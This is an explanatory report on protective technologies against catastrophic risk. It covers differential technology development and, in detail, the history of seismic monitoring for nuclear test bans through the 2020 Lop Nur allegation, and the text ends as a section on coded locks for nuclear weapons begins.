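# Technologies that lowered catastrophic risk: historical cases, what they share, and what they imply for AI safety tools

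## What it means for a technology to lower catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does lasting damage to civilization. The usual examples are nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and a severe pandemic. A protective technology is one that lowers such a risk. Governments, companies and scientists have built telescopes that search for asteroids, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from firing without a code, and vaccines that developers can adapt quickly to a new virus. Some of these appear to have made a catastrophe less likely or less deadly. Other technologies built for the same purpose failed.

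Catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Neither thinning of the ozone layer nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan met that definition. Bostrom classed ozone thinning as a global but "endurable" risk, meaning one that humanity could recover from or find ways to live with. Either event could still be a catastrophe if it killed enough people or did enough lasting damage, and most practical experience with protective technologies concerns dangers of this size.

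### Three ways to lower a risk

A technology can make a dangerous event less likely, give people warning of it in time to act, or limit the harm once it has begun. A simple product shows how these relate:

risk of catastrophe = chance that the event happens × chance that it becomes catastrophic if it happens

Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 10 percent chance of starting in a given decade, and an outbreak that starts has a 20 percent chance of growing into a catastrophe. The risk for the decade is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak lower the risk to 1 percent, and so does a vaccine that halves the chance of an outbreak growing. A warning lowers risk only if people can act on it to make the event, or its growth into a catastrophe, less likely. Decades of notice about an asteroid may allow engineers to deflect it, which lowers the chance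 of an impact. Early notice of an outbreak gives doctors time to contain it, which lowers the chance that it becomes catastrophic.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, expresses the probability of human extinction, *p*, as the product of three factors, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any factor halves *p*, but the effect of subtracting a fixed amount from one factor depends on the others. In the outbreak example, taking five percentage points off the chance of an outbreak removes one point of risk, but it would remove four if 80 percent of outbreaks became catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should ask which factor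 they can halve the most times with their budget. A factor close to 100 percent is usually a poor target. For example, a global catastrophe is nearly certain once a large asteroid has struck, so they would spend on avoiding the collision and on securing food for the survivors. With a large budget, diminishing returns make it sensible to spend on every factor that can be reduced.

Estimating a technology's benefit by changing one factor in the product assumes that the other factors stay the same. Risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protection makes it safer or makes it feel safer, breaks that assumption. If laboratories responded to the new vaccine by running twice as many dangerous experiments, the chance of an outbreak could rise from 10 to 20 percent while the chance of its growing fell from 20 to 10 percent, returning the risk to 2 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues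 acknowledge such interactions but leave them out of their calculation. One of their examples is a pandemic in which traffic restrictions slow both the disease and the research on a treatment.

Even a protection that works leaves some risk, called residual risk. For a monitoring system, part of this risk comes from events below the detection threshold, the smallest event that the system finds reliably. This matters more when there is an adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes behavior to get around a protection. A government that wants to hide a nuclear test can learn roughly where the threshold lies and try to stay under it, whereas an asteroid can't change its orbit to avoid a telescope. When there are opponents, the offense-defense balance also matters. It compares the resources needed to do harm with those needed to prevent it. A technology is defense-dominant if its spread helps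 those who prevent harm more than those who cause it.

### Differential technology development

Differential technology development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they counter. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the first example may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in Warring States China who spread knowledge of siege defense to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg credits the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but a version of it, "differential technological development", already appears in the 2002 paper.

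Bostrom argued that bans on technologies are hard to enforce everywhere. In a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it requires no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation of a ban on weapons that copy themselves in the natural environment could end humanity. People have some control over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean working on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

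Sandberg's survey of past bans gives the argument some support. Bans tended to hold where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one authority made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail where small groups could develop the technology cheaply and had strong reasons to. No ban was completely effective. Sandberg also points out that one defector can defeat a ban, whereas one willing funder among many can be enough to get a protective technology started.

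Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. Bans, like house locks, can be worthwhile even if they don't stop the most determined people. Nielsen suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even though no law prohibited them. This correction seems fair. It is compatible with Bostrom's strategy, whose definition always included slowing dangerous technologies, but it means the strategy need not rely solely on speeding up protective ones.

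Later writers nonetheless put more weight on acceleration. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that it may be too hard to prevent a risky technology, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to it could still reduce the danger. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Its model was clean energy, which governments had advanced ahead of the market because of climate change. Sandberg, a co-author, adds that the price of solar modules fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped, so early support made later progress cheaper.

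According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the strategy works only if people can foresee or identify what a technology will do and can change its timing. They found that both are sometimes possible, and named synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as fields where the approach looked promising. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument but changes the name.

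"d/acc" is a later, related idea proposed by Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and differential. It grew out of his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted more caution about AI. d/acc also has a political side, which has no real counterpart in Bostrom's paper. In *d/acc* (2025) Buterin argues that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies do best when defense is easy, and that where defense is hard the likely result is conflict followed by rule of the strongest. A supporter of d/acc could therefore reject some protections that Bostrom would accept. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies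 worth pursuing vigorously, since it makes rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and notes that many people regard it as a tool of tyranny.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues sort protective technologies into three kinds by how they relate to the danger. A safety technology is part of a dangerous technology and makes it less dangerous, as a coded lock does on a bomb. A defensive technology is separate from the danger and detects it or limits its harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute technology provides the same benefit as a dangerous one with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

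The division is useful mainly because it shows who has to cooperate for a protection to work. The owner of the dangerous technology has to accept a safety technology, and may resent it. The people at risk can often adopt a defensive technology on their own. A substitute spreads only if users of the old product switch, so its price and performance matter as much as its safety.

Some technologies are hard to classify under these definitions. Sandberg gives seat belts and airbags as examples of defensive technology because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged. But carmakers build them into the car, so by the definitions above they fit better as safety technologies. Sandberg also counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technologies, but this report counts a seismometer that records a distant nuclear test as defensive, because it does nothing to the bomb. Asteroid surveys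 are hard to classify because the 2022 paper is about technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies, and asteroids are not a technology. Bostrom's 2019 restatement of the strategy, which Nielsen quotes, also covers risks from nature, and on that reading an asteroid survey is a defensive technology.

A harder problem is that informed people disagree about whether a given technology is protective. Nielsen's examples include missile shields and the nuclear forces a country keeps to strike back after an attack. Such forces can devastate another country, but their stated purpose is to prevent anyone from using nuclear weapons. Judgments also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers, such as destructive nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective.

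Experts close to a technology can misjudge it too. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells the story, thinks foresight is more reliable when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

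### Why success is hard to prove

A claim that a technology lowered a risk is a claim about the counterfactual, or what would have happened without it. Such claims are unusually hard to establish for catastrophes. A factory can count injuries before and after it installs guards on its machines, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a lock on a weapon prevented, because there is no record of a war that didn't happen.

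The rarity of catastrophes makes it harder to tell whether a technology has lowered the risk. Consider a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a new technology that may have cut this to 0.5 percent. If the technology did nothing, the chance of fifty years without the catastrophe is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent. If it worked, the chance is 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or about 78 percent. Fifty years without the catastrophe are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the technology worked as if it did nothing. Someone who initially gave the technology a 50 percent chance of having worked should raise that to only about 56 percent. The period without a catastrophe would have to last almost 600 years to be twenty times as likely with a working technology as with a useless one.

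The historical record may also mislead us about the most extreme risks. Bostrom points out that humanity's long survival does not by itself prove that natural extinction risks are low, because nobody would be around to observe an extinction. How to correct for this was an open question in 2002, and Bostrom did not resolve it.

Other causes usually act alongside the technology. Governments sign treaties, political relations improve, and sometimes people are lucky. A technology and a treaty can also depend on each other, as when governments sign only because the technology lets them check compliance, and then there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Better evidence tends to come from narrower observations: whether a device worked in trials, what happened in near misses and milder events of the same kind, and how places or periods with the technology compare with those without it.

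For each case, we first need to establish how great the danger was before the technology arrived, then what the technology changed and what else could explain the change. Who paid for the technology also matters. Bostrom notes that reducing existential risk is a global public good, meaning it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, so markets may supply too little of it. The same reasoning applies to many smaller catastrophes.

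Six of the cases are apparent successes: seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, coded locks on nuclear weapons, asteroid surveys, vaccine platforms, pathogen surveillance, and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. They were chosen, not randomly sampled, to cover all three kinds of protective technology and dangers both with and without an adaptive adversary. Successes picked by hand cannot show what causes success. If all six had steady government funding, for example, many failed projects may have had it too. Missile defense is therefore included as a contrasting case. A single contrast cannot establish a cause either, but it can rule out some easy explanations, since any condition that missile defense shared with the six was not enough by itself.

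Bostrom's account of existential risks also gives a reason to doubt that we can learn from such cases. He argued that these risks allow no trial and error, and that institutions shaped by experience with other dangers may fail against them. People noticed some past dangers in time to develop a remedy. A technology that suited such a danger may be a poor guide to one that gives no second chance, so the evidence in every case includes how much time people had to react.

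## Seismic monitoring of nuclear test bans

A ban on nuclear tests lowers the risk of nuclear war indirectly. Governments test bombs to develop new warheads and to check that existing ones are safe and reliable. A ban that holds therefore slows the improvement of arsenals and makes it harder for more countries to acquire nuclear weapons, as *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German research institute SWP, argues. But few governments will accept a ban if they think a rival could break it in secret.

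Tests in the open air are easy to detect because they release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A deeply buried bomb may release no debris, but it still shakes the ground, and seismometers can record the shaking thousands of kilometers away. Unlike a coded lock, a seismometer can work from another country, although stations close to the test site detect more.

### From a tremor to an estimate of yield

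*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) divides monitoring into four steps: detecting a signal, locating its source, identifying the source as an earthquake or an explosion, and estimating the yield. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT.

Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of wave. P-waves are the fastest and pass through the Earth's interior by squeezing and stretching the rock, much as sound passes through air. S-waves are slower and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves spread along the Earth's surface. A distant station typically records P-waves at around one cycle per second and surface waves at about one cycle every 20 seconds.

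Because the ground is never completely still, a detector has to pick these waves out of background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method, which compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Seismologists can lower the detection threshold by combining the records of many instruments in an array. Ideally, sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 would be four times as sensitive as a single instrument, but the gain is smaller in practice.

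To locate the source, analysts compare the times at which the P-wave reached different stations. They generally need several stations because they must find the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. They must also determine which signals came from the same event. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves similar in size to those from RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957 that was the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, first announced that no station more than 400 kilometers away had detected RAINIER. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales found that the Alaskan record contained numerous signals of about the same strength within 24 hours, so by itself it was poor evidence that the station had detected the test.

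Identification, or telling an explosion from an earthquake, was the hardest step. In 1958 the only accepted method was "first motion." An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground up at all distant stations. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. The reasoning was sound, but the method proved very unreliable because P-waves often grow gradually out of the noise, and an analyst then can't tell which way the ground first moved. Western experts also worried that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires at a station.

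A better method was to compare the magnitude calculated from P-waves, a type of body wave (*m*<sub>b</sub>), with the magnitude calculated from surface waves (*M*<sub>s</sub>). Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong P-waves. An American test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had an *M*<sub>s</sub> of only 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same *m*<sub>b</sub> would have had an *M*<sub>s</sub> of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than the earthquake's would have been. The usual gap is narrower. In a comparison of Nevada explosions and earthquakes from 1971, it averaged 0.8 units, or a factor of about six, but the two groups stayed separate even below *m*<sub>b</sub> 4.

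Seismologists can recognize 90 percent of events of *m*<sub>b</sub> 4.5 or more as earthquakes without comparing *M*<sub>s</sub> and *m*<sub>b</sub>, because these events occur more than 30 kilometers down or more than 25 kilometers out to sea. The *M*<sub>s</sub>:*m*<sub>b</sub> method could identify the remaining 10 percent. Richards and Zavales conclude that seismologists discovered the method too late to affect the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

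### Negotiating with almost no data

Those negotiations began with the Conference of Experts, a meeting of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists in Geneva in July and August 1958. RAINIER was still the only underground nuclear test with usable data. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations, called control posts, and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations. The delegates agreed on a British compromise of 160 to 170 control posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. They expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

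The agreement soon broke down. In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests in Nevada, two of which gave useful seismic data. American officials concluded that the planned network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. No government would accept hundreds of foreign inspections a year. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number for those two countries was close to zero.

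Richards and Zavales trace the error to several separate estimates that all made monitoring look harder than it was. Romney thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected a dense global network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but a less dense network later did so down to 3 to 3.5. He also overestimated the size of explosion needed to produce a given magnitude.

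The last mistake is easiest to see with magnitude 4.75, which later became the center of the negotiations. The relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y*, in kilotons, has the form *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*. Romney apparently used *a* = 3.9 and *b* = 2/3. Setting *m* to 4.75 gives log *Y* = (4.75 − 3.9) ÷ (2/3) = 1.275, so *Y* is about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main test sites gave different answers:

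| Relation | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* (about 1959) | assumed for underground tests generally | 19 kilotons |
| *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* (1981) | Nevada | about 10 kilotons |
| *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* (1992) | eastern Kazakhstan, main Soviet site | 2.5 kilotons |

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, with a quota of about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. A month later the Soviet Union, which had not yet exploded a nuclear bomb underground, accepted the threshold but not the quota. Neither side knew that the threshold would have limited Soviet tests in Kazakhstan to a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada. The yield at a given magnitude differs between sites because some rock turns more of a bomb's energy into seismic waves, and because waves weaken faster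 under some regions than under others.

A second doubt was whether monitoring could detect a country that deliberately hid its tests. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organization close to the US Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The method is called decoupling because the empty space partly separates the explosion from the surrounding rock. Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it.

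### The Berkner Panel and Project Vela

The US government responded to these doubts by appointing a panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel reported that decoupling would probably reduce the apparent yield by a factor of ten, far less than Latter's figure. It recommended arrays of 100 seismometers instead of ten, and modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. It also asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, compared with previous US support for pure seismology of about $0.7 million.

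The US government funded the research through Project Vela, a program of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The program's best-known product was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded earthquakes as well as nuclear explosions, and their data helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s. This scientific value gave seismologists abroad a reason to take part that was unrelated to American intelligence.

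Vela research soon lowered estimates of the yearly number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40. By August 1962 only 10 to 15 a year seemed likely to remain unidentified. But the research also showed that depth estimates could be badly wrong. In December 1961 American scientists exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 meters down in a New Mexico salt formation, and the seismic data put it at a depth of 130 kilometers. A Soviet proposal would have classified an event at that depth as an earthquake. Correcting for regional differences in the Earth's crust could fix such errors, but nobody had the data to do this for every part of the Soviet Union.

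Some of the doubts of the time were therefore reasonable, since seismologists had very little evidence and honest experts could be wrong by a wide margin. But technical doubt also suited people with political aims. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, wanted to continue testing and argued that a country hiding tests would always have the advantage over those trying to detect them. Soviet negotiators wanted few foreigners on their territory. They refused to consider the 1958 Nevada data because the seismometers used there differed from the agreed type, although the Nevada instruments had performed better in a trial. When Soviet scientists reported in 1960 that 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia had produced waves equivalent to those from a five-kiloton test in Nevada, Latter would not accept it without more details. The report was an early hint that the relation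 between magnitude and yield varies by region.

Richards and Zavales think governments were asking their scientists the wrong kind of question. A seismologist can estimate how many explosions of a given size a network would miss. Whether that number is acceptable is a political judgment, because it depends on how dangerous a secret test would be and how much a government wants the treaty. Deciding what miss rate to accept when verifying an agreement on AI would also be a political judgment.

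### Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal

By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections and automatic seismic stations to allow in the Soviet Union. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. The United States thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviet side offered three. In hindsight the gap looks small, since better analysis would have ruled out nearly all the suspicious events as nuclear tests. But this gap may not have been the real obstacle to a complete ban. Khrushchev's government regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, and Richards and Zavales judge that the US Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

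The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests by prohibiting tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions because the parties assumed they could detect violations with their own instruments from outside each other's territory. Fallout had turned public opinion against atmospheric tests, and underground tests produced little fallout. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground test program continue and that the United States improve its monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

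Good monitoring was not enough to produce a complete test ban. By the late 1960s, monitoring methods had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. With that network, they could have detected events about ten times smaller. Yet negotiations for a complete ban did not seriously resume for a generation. In the three decades after the talks failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The partial treaty greatly reduced fallout, and the last atmospheric test took place in 1980, but Richards and Zavales find little sign that the treaty slowed weapons development.

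It is unclear whether better monitoring in 1963 would have led to a comprehensive test ban. Pessimistic estimates of what monitoring could detect created the demand for inspections, and the talks broke down over that demand. But support for a ban stayed weak after the estimates had improved. A tool that arrives a few years late may miss a political opportunity, but the history doesn't establish that support in 1963 was strong enough for a comprehensive ban.

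### The threshold treaty and the joint experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions that large were easy to detect, but their size was hard to measure, and accusations that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit soon became common in the American debate.

The formulas in the table suggest why. A 150-kiloton explosion in eastern Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew that the two regions differed and corrected for it, but they disagreed on how large the correction should be. A small change in it could make a legal test look like a violation. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection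 of articles, notes that the treaty was still stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration because of the arguments over cheating.

Nobody outside the Soviet program knew the true yields of its tests, so more records of distant explosions could not settle this. In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The teams buried a cable close to the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the yield without distant seismometers. They could then compare this yield with the seismic magnitude. The treaty took effect in 1990, after each country had conducted roughly 300 more underground tests.

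The experiment removed a technical obstacle, but it took place only because relations between the two countries had improved enough to allow foreign scientists onto a nuclear test site. Better relations might have led to ratification anyway, so it is uncertain how much the experiment contributed.

### The 1996 treaty and its monitoring system

The end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and multilateral negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in 1994. The negotiating body required consensus and could not reach it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996.

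The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, because its drafters thought a minimum yield would create a loophole. No instrument can verify a limit of zero from a distance, so the treaty combines several kinds of evidence. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. Seismic stations detect underground explosions, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases, which are essential evidence because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

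The treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026), puts the system's detection threshold at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. This is good evidence of its sensitivity, but weaker evidence of how well it would work against a country that adapted its tests to evade detection, since North Korea announced its tests and had no reason to hide them.

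Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested. Monitoring probably contributed to this decline, because it makes a large secret test very risky, but there were other causes too. By SWP's count the United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, so both already had a great deal of data. The United States now maintains its warheads with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and small tests that produce no self-sustaining chain reaction, at a cost of $10 billion to $16 billion a year. A ban hinders such a country less than it hinders China, which had tested only 45 times. Nobody knows how many tests governments would have carried out without the monitoring system, let alone how much more likely nuclear war would have been.

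### The faint signal of June 22, 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide it. The claim posed a harder problem for the monitoring system than the North Korean tests had. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes it as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

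Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. The station is 720 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw saw very little chance that the event was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO had initially said that its system detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said they were far too weak for it to determine their cause. The two statements are compatible, because a network can record a faint tremor without detecting anything consistent with a nuclear test, although Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain.

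*A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the known Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996, so the waves of the 2020 event were about 140 times smaller than those of the weakest of these tests. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors nuclear tests, estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tons if the source was an unmuffled explosion. The formula for eastern Kazakhstan gives about 5 tons and the one for Nevada about 36. Neither formula is meant for explosions this small, or for Lop Nur, so their results are only a rough check.

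Most of the usual methods fail for such a weak event. Its surface waves, for example, are too small for the *M*<sub>s</sub>:*m*<sub>b</sub> comparison. NORSAR instead compared compressional waves with shear waves at the Kazakh station, and found the strong compressional waves that an explosion would produce. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station, depending on the direction in which its waves leave the fault. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that the evidence was not conclusive (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Larger events are easier to identify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) reports that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the same test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more closely than those of past tests.

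The location is uncertain too. Osugi notes that the CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometers from the test site, while SWP puts the source directly beneath the site. NORSAR said it could not locate the source precisely. The disagreement matters because SWP treats the two signals as a sign of decoupling, in which the first could be a bomb exploding in a cavity and the second the cavity collapsing. If so, both should come from the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for them are about 60 kilometers apart. That gap may be within the uncertainty of the coordinates, in which case the data neither contradict nor support the collapse theory.

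SWP's estimate of the yield has a similar weakness. It can't be evidence that a muffled test took place, because it assumes that one did. SWP starts from an American estimate of 10 tons, assumes that a cavity muffled the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, and arrives at 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical blasts used in permitted weapons experiments are smaller.

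Decoupling works, within limits. The strongest effect on record, in salt, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, well short of the factor of 300 that worried negotiators in 1959, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. The effect is expected to be much weaker in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, according to the same report. Someone planning a secret test can't be sure in advance how strong the effect will be. Radioactive gas may also leak through cracks in the rock, and satellite images may show the construction work. Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces from the alleged 2020 test, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the images that settled the question either way.

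Better analysis of old data can lower the detection threshold. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's catalog for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Comparing new recordings with the waveforms of past events from the same area can reveal signals about ten times weaker. Kitov applied this method to the data for June 21 to 23, 2020, and found 30 events, compared with one in the official catalog. Most occurred during the working day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed them yet, and Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test. A lower threshold therefore leaves many more small tremors to explain.

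The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the allegation. The monitoring system did rule out a large, unmuffled test in the area, which limits what a secret program could learn. However, according to the National Academies report, tests of under 100 tons can still help with safety checks and some simple designs.

### A treaty still not in force

Osugi explains that in cases like this, the 1996 treaty would let members ask China for clarification or request an on-site inspection. The member states, not the CTBTO, would then judge what had happened. But these provisions apply only once the treaty is in force, which requires all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology to ratify it.

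Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts that anyone could verify compliance in Russia and China. The inspections cannot begin until all nine countries ratify, and the nine include both the accuser and the accused in the 2020 case.

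Support for the treaty is still growing elsewhere. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported a total of 179 ratifications. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) describes one of the latest. But the monitoring system is short of money. SWP notes that the American contribution for 2026 was still outstanding in August, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the system's work.

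The voluntary halt to testing is also in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the energy secretary soon played this down. Russia's defense minister then proposed preparing for tests in the Arctic. The UN's disarmament chief has warned that any new test could lead to others and start an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

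On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to study how to recognize low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026) reports that the work concerned decoupled explosions of the kind Washington accuses China of hiding. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. China and Russia had declined an earlier American invitation to send observers to Nevada.

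## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It is meant to stop thieves and officers acting without orders, who should not have the code even if they have the weapon. A PAL has to be installed in the weapon or its arming equipment, which requires the cooperation of the armed forces. They have reason to fear that the lock will stop them from firing when they should.

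Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate order arrives and never go off without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls this the "always/never dilemma" in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate. To deter an enemy, the weapons must work even after an attack has wrecked headquarters and communications. An enemy who thought a first strike could make the arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike first. But one unauthorized explosion could start a nuclear war. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it may also block a legitimate launch if the code doesn't get through. Giving many officers the ability to fire makes a legitimate launch more reliable but unauthorized use more likely. Feaver doubts that any balance stays right for long, since it depends on the enemies and technology of the time.

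### Allied airfields and Kennedy's order

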